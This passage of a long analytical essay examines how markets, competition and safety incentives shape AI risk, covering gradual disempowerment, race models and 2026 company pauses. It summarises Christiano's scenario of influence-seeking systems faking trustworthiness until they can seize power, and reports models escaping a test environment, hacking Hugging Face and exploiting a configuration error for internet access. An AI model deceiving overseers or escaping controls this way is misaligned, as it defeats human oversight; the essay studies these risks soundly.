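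A company that keeps more of its income can grow faster, so over time the economy would fill up with companies that pay as little as possible to workers, governments and shareholders. A company owned by other companies, or in effect by nobody, could reinvest all its profits.

Pueyo hopes that rich people who understood this would support limits on markets, since they would be in danger too. But the equation doesn't show that owners would lose control. Shareholders can dismiss managers who never pay them, and a company that grows slowly can survive for decades alongside one that grows fast. Owners would lose control only if the law let companies stop answering to them, or if owners could no longer tell what their companies were doing.

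Alexander didn't expect his story to come true. He thought superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it. The long commercial development of AI since then has made his starting point more realistic, but people still own the companies and buy their products.

### What Christiano expected to go wrong

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) begins by arguing that training AI by trial and error works best for goals that are quick and easy to measure. An AI can try different messages and learn which ones persuade Bob to vote for Alice. It can't learn in the same way to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, because there is no simple way to measure whether he decided well.

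Christiano expected AI to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime might end up suppressing complaints. A company that uses it to raise profits might find that manipulating customers and influencing regulators works better than improving its products. Investors might try to use their profits to change the world, and their advisers might manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

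People would notice many of these problems and choose better measures. Christiano thought this would work until society became too complicated for people to judge the results. They would then need new AI to correct the AI they already had, and would have to train it on measurable goals too. Many people would be getting richer and might not agree that anything was wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind the others. Eventually, human intentions would have little effect on what happened.

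No machine in the story sets out to take control, and the early stages are familiar from lobbying and misleading advertising. But Christiano gives no evidence that the gap is growing. People also pay for accurate information, and AI can help an auditor or a journalist discover what a company is hiding. Whether AI makes society easier or harder to understand will depend on whether these uses improve faster than the misleading ones.

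The second half of the post returns to the idea of machines that rebel. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, either for its own sake or to achieve other goals. These systems would perform well, because being useful would gain them influence. Developers who chose the systems that seemed trustworthy would then be partly rewarding the appearance of trustworthiness. Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce such systems, but thought it very plausible that they would appear by default.

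By then, companies, police forces and armies might depend on AI. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack could cause some automated systems to fail, and those failures could spread. Once people could not recover, influence-seeking systems would no longer have a reason to cooperate. The systems' operators may also have had little warning. If they had quickly fixed every small failure, there might never have been a medium-sized disaster to alarm everyone else.

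In this version, commercial incentives make society depend on AI, and misalignment turns that dependence into a catastrophe. Better alignment would prevent the sudden collapse, but people could still gradually lose influence as they pursued easily measured goals.

### From wages to influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions wouldn't be enough. They think economies and governments serve people reasonably well mainly because they need human work. Voting and shopping help too, but people have more power when they can also stop working. The argument goes as follows:

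1. **People lose wages.** AI does more and more jobs at lower cost, and companies that keep using people lose business. Employers and students stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes replacing people even easier. With lower incomes, people have less influence over what companies produce.
2. **People lose bargaining power.** A strike is useless if the employer doesn't need the strikers. A government that gets most of its tax from AI companies loses less money when its citizens are poor or uncooperative. If it automates its police and army, it no longer needs human officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd.
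3. **People lose influence over institutions.** Elections may continue, but officials increasingly rely on AI to write laws, interpret them and carry them out. AI companies can use their wealth to lobby for more automation. Governments that resist risk falling behind their rivals.

Kulveit and colleagues give a simplified projection in which wages rise at first, then collapse before AI can do every job. People could therefore support automation while they still had the power to prevent it, and object only after losing that power.

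They distinguish between two outcomes. People might remain rich but no longer decide what the economy is for. In the worse case, even without any hostility toward people, automated companies would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, so that people could not afford even necessities in a booming economy.

A related argument is that AI could affect governments the way oil revenue does. Most governments need productive citizens, so they have a financial reason to pay for schools, roads and courts. A government that lives on oil revenue has much less reason to do so. If AI made most workers unnecessary, every government could be in a similar position. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would gain no future taxpayers by hiring them. Some people call this the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse that economists see in oil-rich countries with widespread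 poverty.

Oil states, however, have differed widely in how they treat their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had natural-resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy with generous public services. A government that doesn't need its citizens' work loses less by neglecting them, but it may still provide for them.

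These comparisons probably understate the risk from AI. Oil states still need people to staff their ministries and armies, and some have to prepare for when the oil runs out. A government that had automated everything would need its people even less. But Norway's example suggests that democratic institutions can survive a change in where the government's money comes from, at least if they are already strong.

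*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume AI can keep improving while society steadily takes power away from people. Both trends might not continue together for long. Mass unemployment could reduce sales, bring down governments or provoke attacks on data centres, and any of these could interrupt the investment that AI needs. An interruption might give people time to change course, although a society in turmoil wouldn't necessarily choose well.

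### Whether owners and voters could redirect the gains

There could easily be enough money to compensate everyone. Suppose the world's output starts at 100, and AI doubles it but cuts labour's share from 52 percent to 10 percent. Labour income would fall from 52 to 20, while other income would rise from 48 to 180. Governments could make up the whole loss by taking about 18 percent of that other income, which would still leave its recipients with roughly three times as much as before.

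Governments could also give every citizen shares in AI companies, which Alexander thought would produce a really good outcome, at least temporarily. Citizens would then have an income without having to work, and perhaps a vote at shareholders' meetings.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would make people depend on the state just as it was ceasing to need them. A government that pays everyone's income can threaten to stop paying. Owning shares gives people some protection, but a government that no longer fears its citizens can confiscate their shares or change the rules.

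Pensioners are an encouraging counterexample. Most have stopped working, yet many democracies spend heavily on them, because pensioners vote and younger people expect to grow old. That suggests political rights can protect people whose work nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who pay taxes, serve in the army and can strike, and many of those workers are their children. No country has yet tested whether the same protection would last if almost nobody's work were needed.

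People therefore have more power to demand ownership rights and limits on automated police forces while they still have jobs, savings and votes. If they wait until their wages have collapsed, they may have to rely on others' goodwill.

### Which failures cost companies money

When a company's products are unsafe, customers can leave, insurers can raise their prices or demand precautions, and courts can make the company pay for the harm. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this point to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Carlsmith likewise expected self-driving cars to be quite safe by the time they were common, perhaps so safe that they could have replaced human drivers sooner.

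These penalties are strongest when a failure happens quickly and hurts somebody who can respond. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour. Within months, it agreed to a takeover by a rival. Every trading firm had a clear reason to test its software better, but they didn't go back to trading at human speed because their profits still depended on being fast.

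| Failure | Who suffers | When it becomes obvious | Likely penalty for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading software loses money | Its owner | Within minutes | Severe |
| A cleaning robot injures a pet | The customer | Immediately | Severe |
| An assistant flatters people instead of informing them | The customer | Perhaps never | Small, and sales may rise |
| A system behaves well until it can seize power | Everyone | Too late to correct | None in time |
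| AI replaces most workers | Workers and their families | Over several years | None, and profits may rise |

Insurance works best when insurers have records of past accidents and when accidents happen independently. An insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down next year and knows they won't all burn down on the same day. But if thousands of companies use the same AI model, one fault could affect all of them at once. Insurers also have no records of AI takeovers, and nobody could file a claim after a successful one.

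Lawsuits have similar limits. The injured person has to discover the harm and trace it to a company that can afford to pay. That is reasonable to expect after a car crash, but much less likely if an adviser has subtly manipulated someone for years or if many systems from different companies have contributed to the same disaster.

Customers can even reward a harmful product. Drexler warned that AI services could please the people they harm, as addictive games already do. When customers choose freely, companies have a reason to provide what customers want at the moment of purchase, which may not be what they would want after thinking about it.

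The incentives for safety are therefore good evidence against a future full of obviously defective agents. They are much weaker evidence against a system that hides its aims, since nobody can penalize a company for a danger that nobody has found. They offer even less protection against gradual disempowerment. When a company replaces a worker with AI that does the job properly, the company saves money, the developer makes a sale and the customer gets what they paid for. The worker loses an income and some bargaining power, but can't complain that the product is defective.

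## How competition weakens caution, and when caution has held

A company that loses money when its products fail has a reason to be careful, but it may still take a dangerous risk if that helps it beat a rival. The pressure to take such risks depends mainly on how much of the harm would fall on the company and how much moving faster would help it win.

### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms are trying to build the same AI first, and the winner earns 100. A disaster would cost society 1,000, of which each firm would bear 50. If one firm rushes, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 percent, but the chance of a disaster rises from 1 to 5 percent.

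- The firm's expected winnings rise by 0.30 × 100 = 30.
- Its expected losses from a disaster rise by 0.04 × 50 = 2.
- Society's expected losses rise by 0.04 × 1,000 = 40.

The firm rushes because doing so brings it a net gain of 28. Society gains nothing from one firm winning instead of the other, because the firm's extra 30 comes out of its rival's expected winnings.

This result depends on the assumption that the firm bears only 5 percent of the damage. If it bore all of it, rushing would cost 40 and bring in 30, so the firm would wait. Bearing half wouldn't be enough, because rushing would then cost it only 20. It would have to bear at least 750 of the 1,000, but a court can't collect more than a company owns.

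Rivalry also matters, because if one owner controlled both firms, rushing would only move that owner's money from one firm to the other. As long as the firms are separate, each does better by rushing, whatever the other does. If both rush and each adds 4 percentage points to the chance of disaster, that chance reaches 9 percent and their chances of winning are equal again. Each is then 4 worse off than if neither had rushed. Both would welcome an agreement to go slowly, but each would gain 28 by breaking it.

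The example also assumes that society doesn't benefit from getting AI sooner. If rushing brought forward cures and other benefits worth more than 40, it would be better for society.

### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between any number of teams, each of which chooses how careful to be. The model has these parts:

- **n** is the number of teams.
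- **c** is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ.
- **s** is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **e** is the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI, where c is the team's capability and s is its level of precaution, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The upper limit on capability, µ, measures how much skill matters. If µ is small, the teams are about equally capable, and taking fewer precautions is the easiest way to get ahead.

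The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Suppose all the teams choose the same s, and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

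se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams face a 50 percent chance of disaster and five teams face 80 percent. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to zero for two teams but only to 60 percent for five.

Knowledge makes things worse. If each team knows its own capability, weak teams gamble because they have little chance otherwise. If everyone knows everything, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a close race is very dangerous. With µ = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

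| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams usually add to the danger, but they can reduce it slightly when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. A team weak enough to gamble on safety is then unlikely to be the most capable of five. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk of disaster is 4.0 percent with five teams and 4.7 percent with two.

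Racing also leaves the teams themselves worse off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a formula for each team's expected payoff in this race. With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, each team's expected payoff is 0.25 when nobody knows any team's capability, but it would be 0.5 if both were completely safe. A windfall clause is a promise, made before anyone has won, to share extraordinary profits. It would work like lower enmity, because a company would mind losing less if it still got a share.

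The 50 percent follows from the model's assumptions and is not a forecast. Armstrong and his co-authors assumed that a team that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and worked out only how much competition adds to the danger. They also assumed that second place is worth nothing in itself, that no customer or regulator punishes carelessness, and that the teams choose once, without seeing or responding to what the others do. Nobody has measured µ or e for real companies.

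Secrecy makes teams safer in this model but makes restraint harder in Fudenberg and Koh's, probably because the teams in this model don't respond to each other. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep adjusting their speed. That is closer to how AI companies behave, since AI companies release new models every few months and watch each other closely. Openness therefore seems more likely to help than to hurt, at least where companies are willing to slow down if others do.

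Competitors may not be willing to be careful if the danger seems small. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game between two players, each either always careful or always careless. Two careful players get 59 each. If p is the chance that a disaster wipes out a careless player's winnings, two careless players can expect 68 × (1 − p) each. When a careless player faces a careful one, the careless player can expect 121.6 × (1 − p) and the careful one gets 5.4.

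If p is below about 13 percent, both players do best when both are careless. Between 13 and 51.5 percent, they would both do better if both were careful, but each gains by being careless, so both are careless. Between 51.5 and 92 percent, each player's best choice is to do whatever the other does. Above 92 percent, being careful is the best choice whatever the other does. The exact numbers depend on the game's payoffs, but such models typically have a wide range in which two self-interested players make both worse off.

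### How much risk a society might accept

Competition does harm only if it leads to risks that society as a whole would refuse. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how large a chance of extinction a society might rationally accept in return for economic growth.

Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in each year of use. He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. The risk therefore costs 6 percent of consumption (1 percent of six years' worth), and the growth is worth 10 percent, so society should use the AI. But people value their lives more as they get richer. They should stop when

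v = g/δ,

where v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk. Here g/δ is 10, so society should stop once v has risen from 6 to 10.

How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and v reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with a one-in-three chance of extinction over that time. If γ is 2, v reaches 10 after consumption has grown by 57 percent, which takes four and a half years, with about a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is only 5, and society should never switch the AI on, even if γ is 1.

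In a richer version, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. Jones calculated the largest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited wealth immediately | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unlimited wealth adds little in the lower two rows because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. Longer life adds far more. Halving the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and people who stand to gain a century of life have good reason to accept some risk of losing the years they already expect.

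The results depend heavily on how much weight society gives to the future. If AI brings only wealth, caring more about future generations lowers the acceptable risk. If AI also doubles life expectancy, caring more about future generations can raise the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because they would live longer too.

Jones calls his yearly risks "completely made up". He acknowledges that he treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though many people would disagree. He also notes that he leaves out safety research and the option of waiting. If another five years of work could cut the risk from 5 percent to 1 percent, a society that would accept 5 percent should probably still wait.

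This is the best economic case for going ahead despite a real danger, but it gives little support to companies that are racing. Jones's planner counts every life lost or extended, while the firm in the two-firm example counts only 50 out of 1,000 and would rush even if AI brought society no benefits. People would also disagree about the right level of risk. By Jones's reasoning, poor people should accept more risk than rich people because extra income is worth more to them, but a handful of developers, many of them very rich, are deciding for both groups.

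### When pressure seemed to win

Google may be the clearest example of a company that relaxed its caution because of a rival. It had built a chatbot called LaMDA but kept it from the public, partly because it feared the chatbot would say something false or offensive. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The New York Times reported in December that Google's managers had declared a "code red", and in January that the company planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would take in releasing products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February. The episode shows how quickly a rival can change a company's standards. But the risk at that stage was mainly to Google's reputation, so it doesn't show that a company would do the same if it expected a catastrophe.

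In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter that asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, who launched xAI that July. No leading developer announced a pause. That fits the theory that no developer will stop unless its rivals do, but there are other explanations. Many developers didn't think the next systems would be dangerous. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so agreeing to a pause might have changed little there.

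Written safety policies are better evidence, because companies have said openly in them how they would respond to rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

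With those conditions the clause is defensible, because withholding a dangerous capability achieves less if it is already available to everyone. But the company that wants to release the product also judges whether the conditions are met. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. In August it said it was rewriting the framework, and the new version may not keep the clause.

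From 2023, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if the necessary safety measures weren't ready. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to do this alone. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

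This is close to what the race models predict, and the company named competition as the reason. Its argument could still be correct. A company that falls behind loses influence over standards and may lose its best safety researchers. But every company in a race can make the same argument, including one that only wants the money, so outsiders can't judge a company's motives from it.

Competitive pressure can also weaken caution before anyone makes a formal policy. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report appeared in September, during an event where OpenAI was presenting a new set of more independent AI products.

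### When companies stopped

OpenAI has also slowed work on its own initiative. In July 2026, some of its models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After tests in early August of an unreleased model called Astra, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

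OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, said that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. The company wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

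A longer list of problems led to another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models. One problem was that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

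These pauses are evidence against the simplest version of the theory. In the two-firm example, each firm rushes no matter what its rival does. OpenAI paused in August even though Anthropic had said days earlier that it didn't need to pause, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. The written policy seems to have mattered, because it committed OpenAI to act at a threshold the company had chosen before knowing which model would reach it or what its rivals would be doing.

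The pauses are consistent with a more careful version of the argument, though. In the example, a precaution that cuts the chance of disaster by 4 percentage points is worth as much to the firm as 2 percentage points of its chance of winning, so it is worth taking if it lowers that chance by less than 2 points. A two-week delay might lower it by no more than that. OpenAI also had self-interested reasons to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. A company that has just broken into another company's systems also has to consider how its customers and the courts will respond.

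Companies have held back finished models as well as training runs. OpenAI kept the largest version of GPT-2 private for nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic have given some models to selected partners first. Delays of this kind have mostly been short. OpenAI raised the alarm about Astra on 7 August and had released it as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. On that day, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that demand for the model was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. The halt saved computing power and was unrelated to safety.

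So far, developers have stayed cautious when doing so delayed them by weeks. No leading developer has given up a year of progress while its rivals carried on, which would be a much harder test.

### The attempt to slow down together

By August 2026 all the leading AI companies had signed a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Support for slowing down grew in September. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developing capabilities more slowly so that safety research and institutions could catch up. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said laboratories might need to slow down as AI automated more research and became harder to monitor. Siddiqui reports that Altman talked with staff about a voluntary pause that would be coordinated with rival companies.

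Leaders might sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to go first, as the two-firm example shows. Talking can help even without penalties for cheating, because at intermediate levels of danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether the firms race can depend on what each expects the other to do. Faster progress on safety makes pacing more likely, but racing remains possible even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can move. Firms in that position need some reason to believe their rivals will hold back.

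American competition law makes it risky for rival AI companies to agree to slow down. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers regard the company leaders' public support for a slowdown as an illegal agreement between competitors. Such agreements are legally suspect for good reason, since companies that agree to produce less can usually charge more, and they could use safety as an excuse. A company may slow down alone or ask the government to slow everyone down, but it is much less clear how far rivals may go in arranging a slowdown among themselves. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one.

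There is little sign of a coordinated slowdown, although the lawsuit alleges an agreement. OpenAI paused when Anthropic didn't, and the two companies released competing products throughout the autumn. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". Basu sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start".

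The accord may improve safety inside each company, but it does little about the incentive to rush, because it sets no limit on the pace of development and no penalties. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published later, in October, goes further. It supports combining joint action by developers with government measures that "shift incentives" and help with monitoring, which is roughly the approach the models support. But OpenAI was also asking others to act, and it had not yet published detailed proposals for pacing.

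Governments have not gone much further. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development, but Congress has not passed it. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in October that the president had turned down cooperation with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. In November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on keeping humans in control of AI. No international agreement yet limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

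### Technologies that people restrained

People have slowed valuable technologies before. Katja Grace collected examples in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), where she argued that people worried about AI had been too quick to dismiss the idea of slowing it down.

One of Grace's examples is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators barred human trials of such vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, after an early trial seemed to have harmed some children. No other country brought a vaccine to market in the meantime. The example shows that restraint is possible, but not that it is always wise, since this caution may have led to a great many deaths.

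Scientists restrained themselves in the early years of genetic engineering. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues publicly asked researchers to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers complied, and in February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. Most of the work then resumed, with stricter containment for the riskier experiments. An industry still developed after the pause. The biotechnology company Genentech and its partners produced human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and it went on sale in 1982.

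In *Asilomar 1975: DNA Modification Secured* (Nature, 2008), Berg wrote that the meeting had worked partly because most of the researchers were in public institutions and could speak freely. By 2008 many worked for companies with commercial interests to protect, and he doubted that the same approach would succeed. In this respect, AI in 2026 is much more like the biotechnology of 2008 than that of 1975, so Asilomar offers only modest hope that caution will hold in AI.

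Editing the genes of human embryos is a closer match for a competitive technology. Grace notes that countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of people, even though it might make those countries more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. But restraint is much easier with embryo editing than with AI, because a country would have to wait at least twenty years to benefit from cleverer children, while an AI company can charge its customers next month.

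### Whether a ban only helps someone else

Biological weapons provide the strongest historical support for Vinge's claim that banning a technology only hands it to someone else. The United States renounced them in 1969, and a treaty banning them, which had no provision for inspections, came into force in 1975. The United States complied, but the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history, as Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas document in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012).

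Even so, the Soviet Union gained very little from its secret lead. Vinge assumes that being first brings a large advantage, which was not true of these weapons but may well be true of AI.

The cases differ in whether anyone else had the ability, the motive and the freedom to take the lead.

| Technology | Could others build it? | Did they want to? | Could they escape the restriction? | Did someone else get ahead? |
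|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strep A vaccine | Yes | Not enough to do it | Yes, outside the United States | No |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes | Yes, but colleagues disapproved | Yes, since it was voluntary | No |
| Edited embryos | Yes | Rarely | Not easily, since many countries have laws against it | One scientist, whom China jailed |
| Biological weapons | Yes | The Soviet Union did | Yes, by cheating | Yes |
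| AI, if only the United States banned it | Yes, especially in China | Yes | Yes | Very probably |

Vinge was therefore right to worry about a ban by one country. If American developers had to stop tomorrow, Chinese companies would have the skill and the motive to continue, and an American law couldn't stop them. The same reasoning applies to a company that stops alone for a long time, so Anthropic's explanation for changing its policy is plausible, even though it is also convenient for the company.

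But he thought a ban would fail even if every government feared the technology. Those governments could, however, use their police, courts and customs officers to enforce it. They could inspect the enormous data centres full of specialised chips needed to train a leading model, which are harder to hide than a laboratory growing bacteria. Cheating would still be possible, especially as better methods reduce the computing power needed, so a ban might bring years of delay rather than permanent safety.

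Governments have not tried such an agreement, so its absence today does not show that one would fail. Trump rejected cooperation with China because he didn't want it, and there is little evidence that either country's leaders fear AI the way Vinge imagined.

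## How money and warnings influence each other

Governments may not fear AI the way Vinge imagined, but several founders of the leading AI companies did, and fear was one of their reasons for building it. If warnings about AI helped create these companies, the people who gave the warnings partly caused what they predicted. Money may also have influenced the warnings, because a company can profit from either talking about AI's dangers or denying them.

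### How worried people started AI companies

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman wanted to build AGI, but few investors were interested. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel and his firm invested about $2.25 million in the new company, DeepMind, and became its first major investor. The founders believed that understanding the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Legg told TIME that he would often bring up those risks to see how people reacted, since many found the subject "completely bonkers".

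Musk invested in DeepMind after Hassabis pointed out that superintelligent machines could follow people to Mars. Google then bought DeepMind, and fear of Google became a reason to start another AI company. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was "going to happen anyway", he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email is reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI later that year. In 2021 Amodei and other researchers who disliked OpenAI's commercial direction founded Anthropic, which later accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

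Hassabis had hoped to manage the risks by gathering the best researchers into a single team. *Book review*, an essay about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, describes how OpenAI's founding ended that hope. OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded partly out of fear of AI, but the essay says that OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily in 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar.

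In a February 2023 post preserved by Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman knows why he started OpenAI, but Yudkowsky had publicly criticised him, so the superlative may have been partly a joke at Yudkowsky's expense. The introduction to Thiel is better established because it doesn't depend on Altman's word.

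Thiel doesn't seem to have shared Yudkowsky's fears. *Book review* says he liked DeepMind partly because it was an unfashionable bet, and that by late 2012 he thought AI had become too expensive and too mainstream to invest in further. Gizmodo reports that Thiel apparently described a modern Antichrist in a 2025 lecture as "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg.

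By 2012, large companies had their own reasons to pay for AI. That autumn Geoffrey Hinton and two students showed that a neural network could recognise common objects with surprising accuracy, then auctioned their services. Baidu, Google and Microsoft pushed the price to $44 million, and the bids were still rising when Hinton stopped the auction. The bidders wanted a technology that worked, and they didn't need warnings about superintelligence to see its value. Google later paid $650 million for DeepMind, almost 290 times what Thiel and his firm had first invested.

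The warnings therefore probably led to some AGI companies being founded earlier and influenced who ran them, but companies would have competed over AI even without the warnings. They also affected the terms on which people sold their work. Facebook offered DeepMind's founders more money than Google did, but it refused to rule out military use or accept an independent oversight board. Google agreed to both conditions. Such conditions may not last, however. In 2025 Google dropped its own public promise not to use AI for weapons.

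### Human feedback and scaling laws

A more technical complaint is that people who worried about AI made it easier to sell. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj points to two inventions.

The first is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano and Amodei helped develop as a way of making AI do what people want. People compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the original model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. This helped turn programs that only continued text into useful assistants.

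The second is scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more computing power, data or size. In OpenAI's 2020 version, a language model's error L falls with computing power C roughly as

L ∝ C^(−0.05).

Ten times as much computing power lowers the error by about 11 percent. A developer could train a series of small models, draw the curve and estimate how well a much more expensive model would predict text. This removed one large uncertainty, though it didn't show whether anyone would pay for the result. henryaj says it "derisked" spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and that Amodei pushed OpenAI to use all 10,000 chips in a new supercomputer for one language model, although many colleagues doubted it would work.

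henryaj admits that all this might have happened anyway. Christiano thinks human feedback certainly would have. He has argued that training on examples of good conversations works nearly as well, and that researchers can't study harder problems of control until they have tried the basic solutions. He guessed, with little confidence, that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. His critics reply that human feedback was the main improvement behind ChatGPT, which set off the contest between Google and Microsoft and so may have been worth billions of dollars in extra investment.

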